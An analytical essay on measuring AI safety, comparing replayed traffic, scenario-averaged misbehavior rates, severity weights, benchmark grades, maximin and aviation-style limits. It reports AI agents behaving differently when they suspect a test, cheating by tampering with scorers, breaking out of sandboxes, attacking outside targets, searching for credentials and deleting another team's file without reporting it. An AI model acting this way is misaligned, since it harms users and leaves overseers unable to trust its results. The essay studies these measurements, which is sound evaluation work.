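Replays are harder to make realistic when a model uses tools. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so it has another language model imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between models. When a judge compared replays with the originals, it picked the replay as the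 real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI soon dropped the July format. The August update to the model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a table of hard prompts but no forecasts for ordinary conversations. The GPT-6 Astra card from September also has hard prompts but uses replay only for coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again list hard prompts without a content forecast. Readers of these cards can compare models on difficult conversations, but they can't tell how often a violation would occur in everyday use.

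When OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks, its monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe misbehavior is anything a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The difference is too large to be chance, and it was slightly larger among tasks in which neither model showed signs of suspecting a test. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, which the totals don't show.

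### Common harms and rare ones

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move toward ordinary traffic. For most disallowed content, such as hateful statements, he cares little whether a determined user can extract it, as long as it is rare in practice. His argument is a good one when each harm is small and the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases. For such harms, the hard prompts give a distorted total, and the forecast is the better guide even if it is off by a factor of 1.5.

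The argument gets weaker as a single failure does more harm. thezvi himself objected when OpenAI described the rate of severe misbehavior in coding tasks as low. He read one of the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol as 0.25%, or one task in 400, and thought that was high for actions users would strongly object to.

OpenAI says that targeted tests, including attacks by testers and searches for rare dangers, are still necessary alongside replay. Its example is a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including. Because replay draws on past conversations, it can also miss what people will try once a more capable model exists.

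The GPT-6 Astra card describes a case that replay would probably have missed. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet. Employees' everyday coding tasks would rarely create that situation. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently in a real one.

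Self-harm needs both kinds of measurement because it makes up a small share of traffic but involves many people and can end in death. In the August update, OpenAI found that the rate of unsafe replies in simulated self-harm conversations was 9.9%, up from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. An online experiment with real users showed no increase. Both results could be right, since the simulated users deliberately press the model and most real users don't. But worse outcomes for the few who do would barely change an average over all users.

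Replay is also poorly suited to failures that develop over a long conversation, because it generates only one new reply and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. If the older model had kept a conversation safe for 50 messages, the new model would start from that point, even if it would have let the conversation go wrong much sooner. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

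## Misbehavior rates across designed scenarios, and weighting by severity

Replayed conversations show how often a model misbehaves in situations that people have already put it in. To find out what it would do in others, evaluators invent scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to misbehave, run the agent through each one several times and report the average. If $r_k$ is the share of runs of scenario $k$ in which the agent misbehaves, the headline rate over $K$ scenarios is

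$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

The overall misbehavior rate averages over the designed scenarios with equal weight. A rate of 3% doesn't mean that the agent misbehaves in 3% of its real work, because a scenario's share of the list doesn't reflect how often the situation arises. The rate in a single scenario can be far higher, so 3% isn't an upper limit either.

### How Gray Swan combines its runs

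Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scorer and crossing a forbidden boundary among the kinds of cheating that count. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Some of the 20 models scored as follows:

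| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of the 25 scenarios and then takes the mean of those shares, so each scenario has 4% of the weight. Astra's 0.8% is therefore an average percentage of runs. Faisal describes it as the percentage of scenarios in which Astra cheated, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

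According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If every scenario had five runs, all the rates would be multiples of 0.8%, but 1.1% and 4.1% are not. So some scenarios seem to have more runs than others, perhaps because they come in several variants. A run in a scenario with 20 runs would then count a quarter as much as one in a scenario with five.

With so few runs, the best scores depend on very few events. A model that cheated once in five runs of one scenario, and never in any other, would score 0.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain its lead over Gemini 4 Neon but not its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

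The ranking also applies only to this kind of misbehavior. Gray Swan tested how well agents resist instructions hidden in the material they read, and Google's newest models were among the strongest.

### Three agents with the same rate

Suppose three agents each have an average cheating rate of 4% over 25 scenarios. The first cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The second cheats in 20% of runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20. The third always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24.

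| | Even | Five scenarios | One scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Worst-case score | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Tail average (worst fifth of scenarios) | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Rate if the worst scenario makes up half of real use and the others share the rest equally | 4% | 11.7% | 50% |
| Rate if the worst scenario never occurs in real use | 4% | 3.3% | 0% |

The first agent's rate is 4% for any mix of these scenarios. The third agent's rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often its one bad situation comes up. A company that knows the third agent will never face that situation could use it safely, but someone trying to exploit the agent would create the situation every time.

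Real results slightly limit how the cheating could be spread across scenarios. One scenario can contribute at most 4 percentage points, so the 4.1% for Fable 5.2 must come from at least two scenarios. The 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash must come from at least 16, because cheating every time in 15 scenarios would give only 60%.

Results for each scenario would show how an agent's misbehavior is distributed. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data more coarsely, by model and environment, with an average of 2.3 scenarios per environment. A reader could still recognize an agent like the third one. If its bad scenario shared an environment with two others, that environment would have a rate of 33% and the other ten would have 0%. The test items are private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't judge how closely a scenario resembles their own use.

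Five runs per scenario are enough to separate the first agent from the third but not to measure any one scenario well. An agent that cheats 20% of the time in a scenario has a 33% chance of not cheating in any of five runs. Evaluators need more runs of each scenario if they want to find the worst one and not just estimate the average.

### How the choice of scenarios sets the rate

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the misbehavior rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

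The effect persisted when agents moved to a different problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A scenario's result can therefore depend on what the agent did just before it, and a test that starts every run afresh will not detect this.

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator who included a cheating neighbor in a tenth of the scenarios would report a rate of 0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.2%. If half the scenarios included one, the reported rate would be 23%. The agents would be the same in both tests, and one mix is more correct than the other only if it matches how a company plans to use them.

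### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 would go beyond its limits in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. It reported that the model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

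The fall from 39% to 3.1% is informative even though neither figure estimates a rate in real use. If both models faced the same scenarios, the choice of scenarios can't explain a difference that large. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. To tell those rates apart reliably, Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Fable's rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, and Mythos's was 3.1% in Anthropic's. The tests count different acts in different scenarios, so the similarity of the two rates does not confirm either one. The same model could have scored 1% on one test and 30% on the other without contradiction.

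A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

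A rough calculation shows how much that matters. The audit and the sandbox test are different, but suppose awareness also shaped behavior in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and the model never misbehaved in those. All the misbehavior would then fall in the other 57%, at a rate of 3.1% / 0.57 = 5.4%. If the model would have misbehaved at that same rate in the 43% without the awareness, its overall rate would also be 5.4%. But if it would have misbehaved in all of them, the overall rate could be as high as 46%. Only an experiment that changes the model's belief about being tested can narrow this range.

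Imperfect detection also makes these rates uncertain. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model read each run and flag actions that the rules prohibit or that go outside the permitted scope. This model can miss cheating, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, says its cheating figures show what its current tool detected and are not an "absolute claim" about any model.

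### When every failure counts the same

A cheating rate also gives every incident the same weight. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The headline rate counts this the same as a shortcut that harms nobody.

The damage from cheating can grow while its rate stays steady. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. They might also cheat in ways that are harder to detect, which would lower the measured rate even if the real one stayed the same.

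Most safety benchmarks report how often models fail without distinguishing levels of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. In 166 (79%), the main or only result was the share of outcomes that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard or earlier research. The other 22 relied on the researchers' own judgment, used labels from a language model or gave no reason.

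Coverage was also narrow. Of the benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for risks that their designers had defined beforehand, using fixed prompts or templates. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen behavior. Severity weighting cannot correct for this, because a harm that is missing from the test has no score to weight.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which aim to connect scores with risk. They want benchmark designers to state which risks a test leaves out, as only 72 of the 210 benchmarks did. They recommend calling a result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability because it describes a particular set of prompts. They also propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older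 Anthropic model, and the mix of requests in WildChat. The last column below applies their formula to these figures.

| Kind of request | Not refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

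Yu and colleagues print results equivalent to about 1,150 and 120 for the last two rows. The formula gives those results only if the two rows' shares of real queries are swapped, so one of the columns probably contains a mistake. This affects the conclusion about whether violence or sexual content is the larger source of exposure.

The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. OpenAI's hard prompts show how wrong that assumption can be when a test consists of difficult cases. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be harmless.

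Even with perfect data, multiplying by frequency alone leaves self-harm with 0.1% of the total. A self-harm failure would have to count about 820 times as much as a sexual content failure for the two categories to contribute equally. People would disagree about whether to accept that ratio for answers that could contribute to a death, but leaving out a severity weight sets it to 1. Yu and colleagues recognize this and want benchmarks to combine likelihood with severity.

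### Grades for each hazard and for the whole system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns violation rates into grades. Its first full version covers twelve hazards, which range from defamation and copyright violations to weapons of mass destruction. The grade for a hazard depends mainly on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference built from openly available models:

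| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

An overall grade that applies the same scale to all the prompts together can hide a bad result on one hazard. Suppose each hazard has the same number of prompts and the reference violates the rules in 1% of its answers on every hazard. A system that violates them in 0.2% of its answers on eleven hazards and 3.5% on the twelfth has an overall rate of (11 × 0.2% + 3.5%) / 12 = 0.475%. The system is graded Very Good overall because this is less than half the reference rate, but Poor on the twelfth hazard, where its rate is 3.5 times the reference rate.

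The overall grade is calculated the same way whether the twelfth hazard is defamation or weapons, because the scale has no severity weights. The separate hazard grades do show the problem. A benchmark could keep the overall grade from obscuring it by capping that grade at the lowest hazard grade, or at one level above it.

The grades are also relative to the reference. A stronger reference would lower a system's grade without any change in the system's behavior, except for the top grade, which has a fixed limit of 0.1% violations. That limit allows 100 violations in 100,000 test answers, which may be acceptable for defamation but far too many for instructions on making a weapon.

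### Severity caps in ParseBench-2

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside AI safety, has a limit of this kind built into its scores. It tests programs that convert document pages into text and tables that software can use. Ordinary similarity scores barely change if a program gets one digit wrong on a long page, though that digit may be part of an amount somebody owes.

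Doulcet and colleagues began with a severity policy, which assigns each type of error to a level and sets how far it must lower the score of an otherwise correct page:

| Level | Example | Required drop (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | a wrong value in a form | at least 10 |
| Major | a missing value whose caption is still there | at least 5 |
| Minor | a typo | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | the same table with different markup | 0 |

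They then had coding agents revise the scoring program until its results followed the policy as closely as possible. The final score for a page is

$$S = \min(m, c),$$

where $m$ measures how much of the content the program recovered and $c$ is a severity cap, equal to 1 minus the penalties for the errors found. If a program recovers 99.9% of a page but makes an error with a penalty of 0.12, the page scores 88. More correct text on the same page would not raise that score, whereas in an average it would.

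For tables, adding the cap raised agreement with the policy from 50.0 to 87.8 out of a perfect 100. The formatting score dropped as much as the policy required for 96% of critical errors, compared with 5% for the previous version of the benchmark. That comparison favors the new version, since its designers tuned it to this policy and the old version was not designed to meet it. The policy also requires critical errors to lower the score, but not by more than minor errors do. For example, it would allow a typo to lower the score by 25 points and a wrong amount to lower it by 10.

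Above the level of the page, ParseBench-2 uses fixed weights. Each of its six skills, such as reading tables or forms, has a core collection of pages, and some also have groups of deliberately difficult cases. The score for a skill is

$$D = \sum_g w_g \bar{S}_g ,$$

where the designers chose the weight $w_g$ of each group, and $\bar{S}_g$ stands for the mean score of its pages. Adding 1,000 easy pages to a group would make its average more precise but would not give the group more influence. The overall score is then a uniform average of the six skills.

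The cap keeps a serious error from being averaged away within its page, but not across pages. The core collection for forms has 500 pages. If a program scored 0 instead of 100 on one of them, the collection's average would fall by 0.2 points and the overall score by at most 0.03. A safety benchmark that copied this design would also need to cap the overall score if one catastrophic answer should be enough to fail a system.

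### Who decides how bad a failure is

The obvious objection to severity weights is that someone has to make them up. Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that their policy is "expert judgment, not a measurement". A developer could choose weights that flatter its own model, and two honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten.

The disagreement can matter a lot. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and a language model sorted them by severity. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to report dramatic cases, but the collection still shows how the weights affect a total. The table gives each severity level's share of the total harm under three sets of weights, omitting 27 unrated reports.

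| Level | Reports | All weights equal | Weights 0, 1, 3, 10 | Weights 0, 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Minor | 1,373 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| Significant | 618 | 17% | 42% | 31% |
| Severe | 121 | 3% | 27% | 62% |

Severe incidents, which caused irreversible or critical harm, make up 3% of the total under the first set of weights and 62% under the last. Data cannot establish that a weight of 100 is better than a weight of 10.

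An evaluator who leaves out the weights still weights every failure equally. Of the three sets of weights in the table, this is the hardest to defend, because it counts an incident with no real damage the same as an irreversible loss. Doulcet and colleagues make the same point about pass rates, in which a cosmetic mistake can count as much as a wrong number.

A decision often doesn't require an exact weight. Suppose one agent causes 40 minor failures in 1,000 tasks, and another causes 8 minor failures and 4 severe ones. A plain count favors the second agent, which has 12 failures instead of 40. The weighted totals are equal when a severe failure counts 8 times as much as a minor one, so experts only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 8. An expert who puts it at 20 and one who puts it at 200 would both choose the first agent.

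When estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the choice depends on value judgments that more testing cannot settle. Evaluators can at least fix the weights before they see the results and publish the number of failures at each severity level. ParseBench-2 records errors separately from penalties so that users who disagree with its weights can recalculate the scores with their own.

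## Which weighting fits which safety claim

A company that calls an AI system safe could mean that it does little total harm in ordinary use, that it handles every known kind of case, that it will not fail catastrophically at any point in its deployment, or that an adversary cannot make it fail. Each claim needs its own summary of the test results. The table shows all four summaries for systems A and B from the opening section, which fail on 40% and 2% of rare requests respectively. In the table, a failure on a rare request counts as a catastrophe and does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure.

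| Claim | Summary that supports it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little total harm | Expected harm in a million requests (one ordinary failure = 1) | 401,530 | 23,410 |
| Every known kind handled | Highest failure rate on any kind | 40% | 2% |
| No catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a million requests | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Secure against an adversary | Chance of a failure in 100 attempts at the worst kind | over 99.99% | 87% |

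B does far less total harm than A, but it causes about 20 catastrophes per million requests, so a company could not truthfully promise that B causes none.

### Total harm in ordinary use

If $N$ is the number of uses, $p_i$ the share of real use that unit $i$ makes up, $s_i$ its failure rate and $c_i$ its severity weight, the expected harm is

$$H = N \sum_i p_i\, s_i\, c_i .$$

For A, the harm per request is 0.94 × 0.1% + 0.059 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% × 1,000 = 0.00094 + 0.00059 + 0.4 = 0.40153. The rare requests account for 99.6% of it. For B, the same sum is 0.00282 + 0.00059 + 0.02 = 0.02341, so A does about 17 times as much harm as B.

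These are the same frequencies that made A look better in the opening section. The mistake there was leaving out severity, not weighting by frequency. B looks better than A once a rare failure does about 5 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

The uniform average also favors B, but partly by luck. Since $p_i^{\,t} = p_i \times p_i^{\,t-1}$, choosing a weight exponent $t$ is equivalent to using the real frequencies and assuming that severity is proportional to $p_i^{\,t-1}$. Equal weights ($t$ = 0) imply severities of 1, 16 and 940 for the three kinds of request, and the last happens to be close to the 1,000 assumed here. If the rare requests were harmless questions about old typefaces, the uniform average would still treat each failure on them as 940 times as severe as a failure on the most common requests.

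The worst-case score gives only an upper limit on total harm. B fails on at most 2% of requests of any kind, so its expected harm can't exceed 0.040 per request, which is 1.7 times the true figure. When the highest failure rate is on a rare and harmless kind of request, the limit can be thousands of times too high.

Expected harm treats harm as proportional to the measured failure rate, but Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

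### Every known kind of case

To say that a system handles every known kind of case, an evaluator needs a limit $L_i$ for each kind and evidence that every score $s_i$ is within its limit ($s_i \le L_i$). The summary is the largest ratio $s_i / L_i$. If every kind has the same limit, this ratio is the worst-case score divided by that limit.

A weighted average puts only a loose limit on the failure rate of a unit with little weight. If the average is $S$, the failure rate of unit $i$ could be as high as $S / w_i$, where $w_i$ is the unit's weight. Rare requests make up 0.1% of traffic, so A's frequency-weighted score of 0.193% gives an upper limit of 193% on their failure rate, which rules nothing out. A tail average over the worst 1% of traffic gives a tighter limit, but rare requests fill only a tenth of that tail, so with A's score of 4.9% their failure rate could still be as high as 49%.

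The worst-case score needs data on every kind of case. Suppose there are 50 kinds and the limit on each one's failure rate is 1%. By the $3/m$ rule, 300 tests of each kind without a failure are enough. The evaluator doesn't have to divide the error allowance among the 50 kinds, although they would if they were searching many small groups for one that fails. If any kind has a failure rate above 1%, the chance that it gets through its 300 tests without a failure is less than 5%, so the chance that the system wrongly passes is also less than 5%.

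A zero-failure rule would also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% on every kind of case would have about one chance in three million of passing all 15,000 tests. To tell such a system from a bad one, evaluators need more tests and a rule that permits a few failures. The claim also covers only the kinds of case on the list, and it depends on how the evaluator divides them.

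### No catastrophe over a whole deployment

This claim depends only on the chance of catastrophic failure and the number of uses. Let $q$ be the chance of a catastrophic failure in one use, the sum of $p_i s_i$ over the units where failure is catastrophic. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in $N$ uses is $1-(1-q)^N$, as for aggregate risk. For B, $q$ is 0.001 × 2%, or one in 50,000. Keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over ten million uses would require $q$ to be about one in a billion.

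Expected harm can't support this claim because it adds catastrophes to small failures, so B's total of 23,410 could also come from 23,410 ordinary failures and no catastrophe. The worst-case score omits how often each kind of request occurs and how long the deployment lasts. Over a million requests, a 2% failure rate on a kind of request that comes up once in a trillion would almost certainly do no damage, while a failure rate of one in a million on every request would have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

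Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so even if only one query in a billion caused a catastrophic failure, there would be at least one such failure a day on average.

### An adversary who looks for failures

Past frequencies record what people asked when most of them were not trying to make the system fail. Adversaries choose requests that work, so the frequency of a request comes to depend on how often the system fails on it. Suppose word spreads that A answers the rare requests, and their share of traffic rises from 0.1% to 1%. A's expected harm rises almost tenfold although A hasn't changed. If the company then fixes that weakness, attackers move to another, and the requests that exploit it may have been too rare to appear in last month's logs.

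The relevant measure for this claim is the chance that an adversary succeeds at least once in the number of attempts they can make, using the most effective prompt they can find. At 2% per attempt, an adversary has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. But B's 2% is an average over all rare requests, and some wordings may work far more often. Even the score for the worst kind of request is therefore too optimistic for this claim.

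A low chance of catastrophe in ordinary use doesn't show that a model is secure against attackers either, as the comparison of models C and D showed. The tail average accounts for only limited changes in the mix of requests, but an attacker can send the worst request every time. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt.

No finite test can show that nobody will ever find a failure. A company can more credibly claim that attackers with a stated level of skill, access and time searched for one and found none.

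### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Judging a system by its worst case resembles maximin, a rule from decision theory that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. The philosopher John Rawls made it central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their wealth, talents or position in it. Since any of them might be the worst off, they would judge each set of principles by how it treats the worst-off person.

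John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions because it lets highly unlikely events control them, no matter how small their probability. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore forbids the Chicago job, however safe flying is and however much better the job. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street or drive over a bridge.

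He preferred to maximize expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 1 unit more than the New York job, and dying is worth $L$ units less than the New York job. Going to Chicago is better if the chance $p$ of a crash satisfies $(1-p) - pL > 0$, which means $p < 1/(1+L)$. If $L$ is 999,999, the threshold is one in a million.

The tail average lies between the two rules. Averaged over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, going to Chicago has a value of

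$$\frac{-pL + (\alpha - p)}{\alpha},$$

provided that $p$ is below $\alpha$. This is positive when $p < \alpha/(1+L)$. With $\alpha$ = 1%, the traveler would accept a crash risk of up to one in 100 million, which is 100 times stricter than expected utility but not an absolute ban. The compromise answers Harsanyi's main complaint because a small enough risk stops mattering. It also requires somebody to choose $\alpha$, and it gives no credit for improvements outside the tail.

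*Harsanyi and Rawls*, a university lecture by Gray, lists three reasons for Rawls's caution. The choice is important enough to justify aversion to risk, people may not want to maximize wealth or power, and comparing worst positions requires less precise measurement of utility. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither man made a technical mistake and that they built different moral ideals into the choice situation. In his account, Harsanyi's version gives everyone an equal chance of each position, while Rawls's rules out such probabilities.

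An AI company usually has logs of how often each kind of request occurs, so for ordinary use it has little reason to ignore frequencies. Strict maximin would also be useless for comparing A with B, since either can cause a catastrophe. The worst-case score avoids that problem by comparing failure rates, but it still gives absolute priority to the kind of request with the highest failure rate. If A's failure rate on rare requests fell from 40% to 39.9% while its failure rate on common ones rose from 0.1% to 5%, its worst-case score would improve, even though its expected harm would rise by 11%.

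Harsanyi conceded that maximin is reasonable when it leads to policies about as good as those that maximize expected utility. This can happen when a capable attacker is involved. If the attacker will almost certainly find and exploit the weakest point, the probability of the worst case is close to 1, and the two rules lead to largely the same choices. This argument supports worst-case testing against attackers, but it gives little support for applying such testing to every rare request.

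### Low and high stakes

Whether an average is enough also depends on whether people can correct a failure in time. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, the only thing that matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the mix of requests changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

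Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives this a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

The bound on the average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With $\rho$ = 1, $k$ = 100 and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If a single decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake and the bound rules nothing out. A bound of this form has been proven for a simple class of training problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

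This definition separates severity from reversibility. An agent that deletes an important database has made a serious mistake, but a company with a good backup can restore the data and retrain the agent. Help with a biological weapon may be impossible to undo, and an AI that corrupts its own training could prevent the correction the argument relies on. Those cases belong to what Christiano calls "handling catastrophes", where a good average over many decisions is not reassuring.

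Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards prevent any sudden disaster, but conditions get worse through many small changes that people don't understand. Average performance is enough only if someone can recognize bad outcomes and include them in the average.

### How aviation sets its limits

Aviation regulators have a long-established way to combine severity with probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large airplanes, classifies each way that an airplane's systems can fail by its effects and permits lower probabilities for worse ones:

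| Class | Effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

The limit for minor failures is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to prove they meet it. Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of 100. If the aim were to permit equal expected harm in every class, the implied severity weights would be 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The FAA does not give such weights. It applies the limits separately to each failure condition, so a manufacturer can't make up for an unreliable flight control system with very reliable cabin lights, which a limit on total harm would allow.

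The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of the airplane's systems caused 10% of them. They therefore aimed for less than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target. If an airplane had 1,000 conditions at the limit, the combined rate would be one in a million hours, ten times the target.

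The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability. It warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### What AI rules and company frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part that covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Companies may give these estimates as ranges in percentages and euros, or in words such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

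To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The chapter lets them include risk estimates in the tiers but doesn't require it, whereas CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes this step as comparing risk estimates with predefined criteria. Companies must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in capability and failures of safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Unlike the aviation guidance, the measures on acceptance set no maximum probability, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same estimate.

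The chapter treats adversaries separately, requiring safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Companies must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses written arguments where aviation uses numbers. Under the July version, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This probably requires a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around the safeguards. For models that could sabotage important work, the argument should show that they won't irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

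These arguments concern catastrophe and adversaries, so a low average failure rate would not be enough. But they are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Its own commitments include publishing a report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to an expected-harm calculation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version of the policy went further by committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

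OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger has to meet five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or irreversible, much like Christiano's distinction. Safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the level of assurance needed is very unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California law, while keeping the older one as its foundation.

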